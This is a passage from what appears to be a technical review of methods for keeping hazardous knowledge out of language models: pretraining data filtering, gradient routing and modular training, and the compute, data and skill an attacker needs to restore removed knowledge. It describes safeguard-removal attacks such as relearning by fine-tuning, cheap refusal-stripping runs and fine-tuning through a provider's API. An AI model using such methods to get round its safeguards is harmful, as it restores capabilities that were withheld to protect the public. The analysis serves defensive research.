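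For weapons knowledge, the source of the data may be the more important difference between the studies. A protein model can recover from public sequences with little preparation, whereas a language model would need well-chosen text on a hazardous subject, which could be harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing some virus families did little harm to predictions about others, so restricting data on particular pathogens might protect more than filtering alone.

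### Why facts are easier to filter than dispositions

Filtering has worked less well against toxicity and compliance with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of those models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

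They suggest that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A model can learn a precise fact about a particular virus only from the few documents that contain it. A toxic reply needs no special information, because its words appear throughout ordinary text and the model only has to combine them in an unpleasant way. Examples of toxicity may even help a model recognise what it should avoid.

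Rathi and Radford's test of refusals fits this account. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer everything else, and the model trained with token removal refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered one. They think this model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model cannot use that shortcut for toxicity, because it has seen the words before. The result depended on the kind of filter, since the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

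Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven broad behaviours, such as leaning politically liberal or telling users that their feelings are valid, to examples in fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than pretraining data and used later. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples and used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each behaviour. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For nearly every behaviour, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Training only on coding problems produced many of the same behaviours, which suggests that the model already had them and that almost any training as an assistant brought them out.

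Refusal was an exception, and so was a case the researchers set up deliberately by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the examples that a language model picked out lowered the rate to zero, while removing a random half of the data lowered it only to 13.9%. Misalignment is a disposition, and filtering removed it completely because it came from a separate and recognisable set of examples.

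How concentrated the source is may therefore predict filtering's success better than whether the target is a fact or a disposition. Facts usually come from fewer documents than dispositions do, but there are exceptions on both sides. The experiments with fine-tuning data were small, and their results may not carry over to pretraining. If the idea holds, filtering should work well for specific facts about a pathogen and poorly for the general laboratory sense that helps someone work out why an experiment failed. A model can learn that sense from ordinary biology papers, which no developer would want to remove.

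### What filtering costs a developer

Computing time is the smallest drawback of filtering. Mistakes in the filter matter more. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels and found that when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and they tried filters that removed up to half of all tokens. This harmed larger models less than smaller ones, but the more aggressive filters made performance worse on every subject. Very capable models may also learn from the few hazardous passages that any filter misses, and experiments on models with 1.8 billion parameters cannot settle whether they will.

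Filtering also makes models less useful to scientists. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medicine, and even their more precise token filter slightly lowered biology scores. A weapons filter could be narrower, but much of the text that would help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines.

These choices are also hard to revise once training has begun. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. If experts identify a new hazard after training, it is too late to filter the existing model's data, but the developer can still apply unlearning. Removing too much text is easier to fix, because the developer can train on the missing text later. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer and still quite expensive for an adversary. The protein study suggests that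 it is not so expensive for an adversary when the missing data are public.

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have said that they filter their training data, according to statements cited by O'Brien and colleagues. In August 2025, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these developers had given precise details about what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a commercial filter resembles the ones in these experiments. The risk that a full description might point to the most useful hazardous text is a good reason for some secrecy, but it does not explain the lack of basic figures. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, models, removal rates and test results, and held back only the dataset of filtered documents.

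## Training hazardous knowledge into a removable part

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge even when the user is a vetted virologist, and it still learns from any hazardous text the filter missed. A third approach, between filtering and unlearning, trains the model on all the data but reserves a small group of weights for hazardous text. The developer makes that text change mainly those weights, then deletes them before release.

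### Gradient routing

Ordinarily, any piece of text can change any weight. The model makes a prediction in a forward pass, and an algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the loss to find each weight's gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a set of switches to the backward pass. If $v$ is a point in the network, such as a neuron's output, and $u$ stands for each point that $v$ feeds into, the routed gradient is

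$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 masks the gradient, so no learning signal passes along that connection. The developer can set different values for different text. Masking doesn't change the forward pass, so the masked parts still contribute to the prediction.

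Their method for removing a capability has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch on all the text. On chosen tokens in the forget set, slow, stop or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. Ordinary text trains old and new neurons alike.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

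This leaves the original neurons, along with anything hazardous text taught the layers where no masking applied.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps on ordinary web text and then attacked it with 20 steps on two papers from WMDP's biology forget set. The table shows how far the loss rose above its original level:

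| Test text | After the cut | After repair and attack |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same papers, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Cutting the removable neurons hurt the model's predictions more on ordinary text than on virology, probably because the model had come to rely on those neurons for everything. The damage was greater on virology only after the repair. The model then gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before the cut on the biology papers, and about 3% less on web text. The loss stayed higher even when the routed tokens were excluded, so the method had removed more than a short list of words. But the remaining effect is small, and retraining on two papers is a very mild attack.

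### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

A developer who can label hazardous text well enough to route it could also filter it out. The main argument for routing over filtering is that routing seems to work even on hazardous text that nobody has labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In their explanation, labelled text first creates useful features in the reserved part of the network. When the model later processes similar text without a label, those features are active and help with the prediction. This reduces the prediction error, which puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

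In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single position in a model's activations. The tokens most closely aligned with that position came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. A comparison with another method, DEMix, also supports the explanation. DEMix gives each kind of text its own module but runs only one module per layer at a time, so the reserved module can't help with unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption with this method.

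The researchers tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to make it unlearn stories that mentioned trees or forests. When only some of those stories were labeled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 of the tree and forest stories. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method, and routing was only about as robust as RMU after correcting for routing's general damage to the model.

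### Selective gradient masking when labels are wrong

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method to reduce the damage and the leakage. They reserve some neurons and attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in every layer, and mask the gradients of the weights instead of the signal travelling back through the network. Blocking that signal distorts learning elsewhere and still lets hazardous text change some weights that should stay clean.

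Their method, selective gradient masking, treats text in three ways:

| Text | Parts used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Whole network | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | Shared part only | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The training in the second row prepares the shared part to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them should do less harm.

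To control the labels exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a filter missed even a little of the Spanish, the model still learned some of the language. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, selective gradient masking removed nearly as much of the model's Spanish as a perfect filter did. The masked model's English was slightly worse than that of a model trained with a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish. It was about as good as the filtered model's English 80% of the way through training.

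They also measured how much the shared part had learned from unlabelled Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

Leakage is always 100% for a filter, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In one run with selective gradient masking, the shared part learned as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as it would normally have learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish also produced its strongest gradients in the reserved weights, which is direct evidence of absorption.

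Spanish is an easy case, however, because almost every Spanish sentence looks different from English. A hazardous virology paper shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology. In a more realistic second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

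They report each result as a compute penalty, the percentage of training computation that an ordinary model could save and still do equally well. A high penalty is good for biology and bad for everything else:

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

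Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but far less than the weak filter. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the computation they saved to train on extra general text, while masking uses computation on text whose effect the developer later deletes. Even 5% of the computation for a very large training run costs a lot of money.

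### One training run, several versions

The model has the hazardous knowledge until the developer removes the part that holds it, so the developer can keep both versions, giving the full model to vetted users and the one without that part to everyone else.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July, extend the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The block's output is

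$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 or 0, so the provider can switch a subject on or off when serving the model, or delete the module before publishing the weights.

Text on a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. Ordinary text trains the shared weights, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the shared weights learn to work with or without one. Unlabelled text trains the shared weights and all the modules.

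The main model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computation. The saving depends on how many versions the developer wants. With only two, GRAM would use half the computation.

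Roland and colleagues' experiment on a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories shows the pattern in numbers. They use a compute ratio, which is roughly one minus Shilov and colleagues' penalty, so 1 means as good as an ordinary model:

| Method | Ordinary topics | Kept special topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
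| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model plus LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The removed topics score high even with filtering because children's stories on different topics share most of their language.

The method in the third row is the strongest alternative to GRAM. A developer can train one filtered model for public release, then train small LoRA add-ons on the withheld subjects and give those add-ons only to vetted users. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together because the LoRA add-ons interfered with one another.

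GRAM's advantage was larger when half the training text had no labels. On a 400-million-parameter model, its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, with a small loss on ordinary text. Missing half the labels is an extreme case. Shilov and colleagues report that a classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of hazardous documents, although fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who can tolerate that many false alarms needs absorption less.

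### How cleanly the parts separate

Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate story topics from 4 to 20. Performance on ordinary topics stayed at about 0.88, and performance on removed topics stayed well below performance on kept ones, though the gap narrowed somewhat. These topics, such as alien encounters, are easier to separate from one another than virology would be from immunology.

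Removing knowledge more completely also tends to make the full version of the model worse. In GRAM, a setting controls how often sensitive text may train the shared weights. When Roland and colleagues raised it from never to always, the ratio for kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. In their main experiment they allowed this training half the time, so the shared weights learned directly from virology papers.

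Shilov and colleagues had the same problem. Their Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before they took out the removable part, with an 85% compute penalty, so it would have been little use to a vetted biologist. A looser version reduced that penalty to 30%, but its penalty after removal was 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. The version that was most useful to trusted users therefore left more biology in the public model than filtering would have.

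The evidence on larger models is encouraging but limited. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Both methods removed relatively more of the targeted knowledge as models grew. However, the researchers trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better than expected on the subject it was meant to keep, and they attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients. They measured only prediction loss and do not know whether later training as a chat assistant would weaken the separation.

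### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

All these methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move hazardous knowledge after pretraining. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token.

The REX method adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates unusually often. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts and the router, while training on ordinary text keeps the new experts out of use. The researchers then remove the new experts and apply RMU to the remaining model.

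On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the full version scored 80.8% on WMDP biology and the cut version scored 32.4%. The score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% in the cut version. More than two points of that drop were already present in the full version.

RMU may account for much of the removal. On another model, Intern-S2, cutting out the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the shared weights, where RMU probably suppressed it.

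Jin and colleagues report that REX withstands 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3.5's score rose only to 42.8% with REX, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. But they fine-tuned the model with the removable experts attached and removed them afterwards, which shows that a developer can continue training before release. An attacker would start from the model without those experts, so they couldn't absorb what it learns. The result is therefore weak evidence about relearning attacks.

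### Does a cut model resist fine-tuning better than a filtered one?

Shilov and colleagues cut the removable part out of their Wikipedia model, then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU. The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the attacker needed about two thirds of that amount.

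The cut model had started with slightly worse general knowledge, which could have slowed its recovery. So Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about the same as the cut model's. In this comparison, the cut model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. It also recovered faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the removal was superficial.

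Roland and colleagues also found GRAM about as resistant as filtering, but their attack used only half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as many against filtered models. Roland and colleagues used the same amount for every model size, equal to about a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's training data but only 0.2% of that in the largest's. The greater resistance of large models therefore partly reflects a weaker attack. GRAM did much better than filtering when half the labels were missing, but they measured this before any attack.

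When the labels are good, a removable part protects about as well as filtering, which Maiwald and colleagues easily undid in their protein models. The case for it is that it copes better with imperfect labels and lets developers keep a full version for vetted users.

A developer who cares only about the public version may do better with active suppression during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and interleaved gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, an attacker trying to match an unfiltered model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as they did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models worse at predicting text on subjects they were supposed to retain, though this trade-off was milder in larger models.

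## What recovery costs an attacker

An attacker on DETER's models would need 20 times as many tokens, which is a serious obstacle if tokens are expensive and a trivial one if they cost a few cents. Most studies measure protection in tokens, training steps or points of accuracy, but a funder needs to know what these amount to in money and effort, and whether the attacker has an easier way to get the same help. This suggests that a method for removing knowledge is worth funding in proportion to how much money and effort it adds to the attacker's easiest route, regardless of how low it drives a benchmark score.

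### Scores and costs can rank methods differently

Researchers still often grade unlearning by accuracy on benchmark questions. *EvoMU* (2026), which compares many candidate loss functions, measures forgetting as the drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Its forget set consists of those same questions, whereas Li and colleagues kept the questions out of RMU's training. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's papers and documents as its forget set but also measures forgetting by accuracy on the questions. This accuracy is a fair guide to what a casual user of the unaltered model will get, but it doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs to undo the unlearning.

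The two measures can rank methods in opposite order, so choosing by initial score can mean picking the less durable method. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but its effect wore off much sooner under fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford's RMU model was initially the worst at predicting medical text but needed the fewest tokens to recover.

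An attacker's total cost has five parts:

$$C = C_{\text{compute}} + C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{skill}} + C_{\text{quality}} + pL$$

$C_{\text{quality}}$ is the value of any ability the model loses during recovery. In the last term, $p$ is the chance that the attacker is caught and $L$ is the attacker's loss if that happens. Only the compute term is easy to calculate.

### Compute

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the price is therefore

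$$\text{price} = \frac{6ND}{3600\,u\,F} \times r$$

where $F$ is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that speed the attacker achieves, and $r$ is the rent per hour.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models with 305 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the attack takes $6 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 305\times10^{6}$ operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 has a peak of $989\times10^{12}$ operations per second, runs at 34% utilisation and rents for $4 an hour. On those assumptions, the attack takes about 10.4 hours on one chip and costs about $42. The formula omits part of the attention computation, which would add less than a tenth.

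Maiwald and colleagues reached a similar figure from the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, about 17 hours on two H200 chips. They take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs, put a single run at close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour, and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. If each run had instead taken the full 17 hours, it would have cost $170. This is less likely, because the chips would have been working at only about a tenth of their peak speed.

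The table applies the same assumptions to other cases. Every figure for compute, time and price is arithmetic from the formula, not a measurement.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | ExaFLOPs | H100-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack on an unlearned model | 8 billion | 2 million | 0.1 | 0.08 | $0.32 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a filtered model | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 12.6 | 10.4 | $42 |
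| Same tokens, larger model | 70 billion | 305 million | 128 | 106 | $423 |
| Larger model, tokens in proportion to size | 70 billion | 3.1 billion | 1,300 | 1,070 | $4,300 |
| Training the filtered model from scratch | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 22,800 | 18,800 | $75,000 |

The first row represents the 16-step attacks in Che, Casper and colleagues' study, with at most 64 examples per step and an assumed 2,000 tokens per example. Compared with those attacks, filtering raised the cost of compute about 130-fold, from small change to the price of a restaurant meal.

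The rows for a 70-billion-parameter model are less certain, because nobody knows how many tokens such a model would need. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more compute for recovery, and they think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the refusal training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. Restoring a willingness to answer is easier than restoring missing knowledge, so the $200 is best read as the cost of recovering suppressed knowledge.

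An attacker may also want only part of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues' three-billion-parameter protein model regained its ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins with 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of compute, which cost about $16 to $23. Recovering its general ability to fill in hidden amino acids took about three times as much compute.

The last row of the table gives the most that a removal method can make an attacker spend, because the attacker could always train an equivalent model from scratch instead. That limit is $75,000 for a small research model. It would be far higher for a leading commercial model, so removal could offer more protection there, but no experiment has shown that any method does.

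### Data

O'Brien and colleagues expect training data to be the bottleneck for attackers. Their main evidence is that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, from which they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to put together a suitable set of documents.

The $200,000 figure is weaker evidence of an attacker's costs than it appears. Li and colleagues attach it to the multiple-choice questions, which experts wrote in three subjects at roughly $50 a question. An attacker needs documents to train on, and questions only to check progress. Li and colleagues collected papers for the biology forget set from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the documents were largely available already. Experts still had to decide which topics mattered, and that may be the hardest part for someone who doesn't know the field.

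Real weapons knowledge may differ from a proxy like WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a truly hazardous dataset would take rarer expertise to assemble, and that it is not well understood how the effort spent on such a dataset affects the result of training on it. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments, by contrast, the data cost almost nothing because the viral sequences were public.

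An attacker might ask another AI model to write the training text. Hu and colleagues did this for their relearning attacks on WMDP, and the background text it wrote restored most of what several unlearning methods had hidden. Those models still had the knowledge, so the text only had to bring it out. A filtered model would have to learn the facts from the text, and the evidence on whether it could is poor. The only AI-written text that O'Brien and colleagues tested was biology that was deliberately wrong.

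Even if training on accurate model-written text restored the removed knowledge, it would be of limited use to the attacker. A model that can write correct documents on a hazardous subject already contains that knowledge, so the attacker could question it directly. Copying the knowledge into a second model makes sense mainly when the first is expensive or closely monitored and the attacker wants a private copy.

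How hard it is to get the data for an attack therefore depends heavily on whether the unlearning method removes knowledge or suppresses it. Against RMU, Łucki and colleagues needed only ten unrelated examples, which were freely available. Against a good filter, the attacker needs data on the missing subject. That data could be freely available, as public protein sequences are, or out of reach for most attackers if only a few specialists have the knowledge.

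### Skill, lost quality and the risk of getting caught

Fine-tuning takes some skill, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will have neither the ability nor the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. It identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Someone who can run a short attack can probably run a long one, so a method that multiplies the number of steps by a hundred increases the compute needed but hardly increases the skill needed.

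Skill matters more if the attack is unreliable. Deeb and Roger had to search longer for settings that worked against RepNoise. Twenty failed attempts at $42 each cost $840, which is affordable, but the attacker must also be able to tell a failed attempt from a successful one. A researcher can do this easily with multiple-choice questions, but a novice who wants detailed guidance on an unfamiliar subject has no reliable way to check whether the restored model's answers are right.

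Relearning reduces a model's quality only slightly. When Maiwald and colleagues restored a 650-million-parameter protein model, they closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats in prediction loss on viral proteins, while loss on non-viral proteins rose by only 0.011 to 0.026 nats. After fine-tuning on the same laboratory measurements, the restored three-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one performed almost equally well. Recovery was less complete on individual tests, where the restored models still trailed by up to 0.136 in rank correlation. Crude unlearning can do much more lasting damage, but that damage also affects honest users, and the developer could have caused it more easily by releasing a worse model.

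The risk of getting caught could outweigh all the other costs, and it varies the most between routes. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of being detected and would pay $1 million to avoid it. The risk then adds $50,000 to the cost of a $42 attack. The chance of detection is close to zero on an open-weight model, because the attacker can work offline or rent a single chip for an afternoon, as thousands of other customers do. On a closed-weight service, the provider can monitor what customers upload and ask.

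Monitoring can make an attack unattractive even when it is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten adversarial examples, through OpenAI's own service and for less than $0.20, compromised its refusals. The paper uses this to argue that closed models share the weakness of open ones. That is true of computing cost, but the attacker needs an account with the provider, which can inspect the ten examples.

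### The cheapest route

Relearning is only one of the attacker's options. They can put documents in the prompt, use a different open model, or use no model at all and rely on books, web searches and other people. If $C_i$ is the cost of getting a given amount of help by route $i$, then a rational attacker pays

$$C_{\text{attack}} = \min_i C_i$$

Raising one $C_i$ makes no difference unless that route was the cheapest. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

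| Route | At first | Relearning made 1,000 times dearer | Other open models also unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | $40 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Documents in the prompt | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Another open model | $20 | $20 | – |
| No model | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| **Cheapest** | **$20** | **$20** | **$300** |

Even if the removal method improved a thousandfold, an attacker would still pay only $20, because they could use another open model instead. The improvement would raise the attacker's cost only if no other open model were available, and then to at most $300, because the attacker could put the relevant documents in the prompt.

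O'Brien and colleagues kept training short, stopping once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, and it scored 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download, scored 72.4%, and Gemma-3 4B scored 61.0% with fewer parameters. On the cleaned multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 64.6% and the unfiltered model 43.2%. An attacker who spent $42 to restore a filtered model completely would therefore have a weaker model than one they could download for free. This isn't a flaw in the experiment, which needed matched models rather than competitive ones, but the tenfold gain in resistance did not protect anyone by itself.

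Supplying documents takes an attacker little effort when the documents are public. O'Brien and colleagues think that a model then adds little, because a person with the same search tool could find and read the documents without it. That is probably true of looking up a fact but less clear for interpretation and troubleshooting, so the difficulty of this route depends on the kind of help the attacker needs.

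Attackers can also get around a defence without training anything. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that such attacks, which are simpler than fine-tuning, raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 97% in models with safeguards built to resist fine-tuning.

The criterion can mislead funders who judge each project separately. Suppose an attacker can recover the knowledge by either of two routes, each costing $20. Closing only one leaves the attacker's cost at $20, so a funder would reject both projects, even though closing both routes might raise the cost to $300. Funders should therefore assess combinations of projects. A removal method can be worth supporting if someone else is likely to close the cheaper route, but the case for it then depends on that other work succeeding.

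The other weakness is the phrase "in proportion". The effect of a price increase depends on how many would-be attackers have budgets between the old price and the new one. Nobody knows how those budgets are distributed, but it is safe to assume that raising the price from $0.32 to $42, a 130-fold increase, would deter almost nobody seriously planning mass violence. Raising it from $42 to $4,200 is a smaller multiple but would probably deter more people.

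### How much the knowledge helps a novice

Removing knowledge from a model can, at most, leave attackers as badly off as they would be with no model. The best evidence on where that limit lies comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

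The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without any language models, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people less successful, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With rates as low as those observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

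The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

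The internet group shows what novices can do without a model, and the other group shows what nearly unrestricted models add. If the true factor is 1.4, perfectly removing the knowledge from every model would eliminate only that advantage for people like these. That would have some value if many people were trying, but much less than a drop on WMDP from 75% to 31% might suggest. Participants were also limited by more than access to the models' knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

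The 1.4 is not a reliable estimate for current models, which are more capable than those available when the trial ran, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They studied only novices and gave them only four hours of training in using the models, whereas a trained biologist could ask better questions and notice wrong answers. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial gives funders a method for measuring the gap between the routes, but someone needs to repeat it with newer models and more participants.

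### Falling prices, shared copies and step counts

GPU rental prices have risen recently, contrary to the objection that any barrier based on computing cost will weaken because computing gets cheaper every year. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. The company IntuitionLabs checked providers' price lists on 10 October 2026 and found further rises, with Runpod and Lambda both charging $3.99 an hour and Amazon's on-demand rate at $6.88. At hourly rates from $1.70 to $6.88, O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost between about $18 and $72.

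Over a longer period the objection is probably right, since newer chips and better training methods should bring the cost down again. How much that matters depends on the size of the barrier. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a method that makes recovery ten times as expensive delays attackers by about 3.3 years, because $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$. A thousandfold increase delays them by about ten. Either delay could be useful if attackers could barely afford recovery to begin with, but a $42 barrier provides no delay because they can already afford it. The need for data may remain an obstacle for longer, as cheaper chips do not make a rare dataset easier to find.

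The objection from sharing is harder to answer, because once one person restores the removed knowledge to an open-weight model and shares the result, everyone else can download it and spend almost no money or effort. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes many open-weight models that people have already fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

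For an open-weight model, the right figure is therefore the cost to the first person who is both able to restore the removed knowledge and willing to publish the restored model. A hobbyist who strips safeguards for fun might spend $400 but not $400,000, while a government that could spend $400,000 would have little reason to publish the result. So only a very high recovery cost could protect against most people. The objection is much weaker for closed-weight services, because an attacker who restores some knowledge through a customised copy has no weights to share.

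Comparing methods is also difficult because researchers count training steps, and the number of examples in a step varies. O'Brien and colleagues collected the maximum settings from earlier studies. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps of one example each. The developers of TAR, a defence against hostile fine-tuning, ran up to 500 steps of as many as 128 examples each, or up to 64,000 examples in total. Counting steps makes the first attack look six times as strong as the second, although the second may have used 21 times as much data. These figures also show only how long the researchers trained, and an attack may have succeeded long before training ended.

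Converting steps to total compute removes much of the problem, provided everyone agrees on what counts as recovery. Maiwald and colleagues count the operations needed for the attacked model to match an unfiltered model of the same size. They give a range because they test the model only at intervals. Unlearning researchers could do the same with the original model as the target, and report both the compute used by the best attack they found and the compute used to search for it.

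## How the way a model is released changes what unlearning is worth

The difficulty of relearning removed knowledge matters only for attackers who can train the model. The developer largely decides who can do that when it chooses how to release the model.

| Release mode | What an attacker can do | Is relearning possible? | What unlearning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Train, edit, prompt, copy and share the model | Always | A delay, usually a short one |
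| Service with fine-tuning | Upload training data and prompt the resulting copy | Yes, if the data and the copy pass the provider's checks | Some protection, if it survives customers' training |
| Plain service | Send prompts | No | A second barrier behind classifiers and monitoring |
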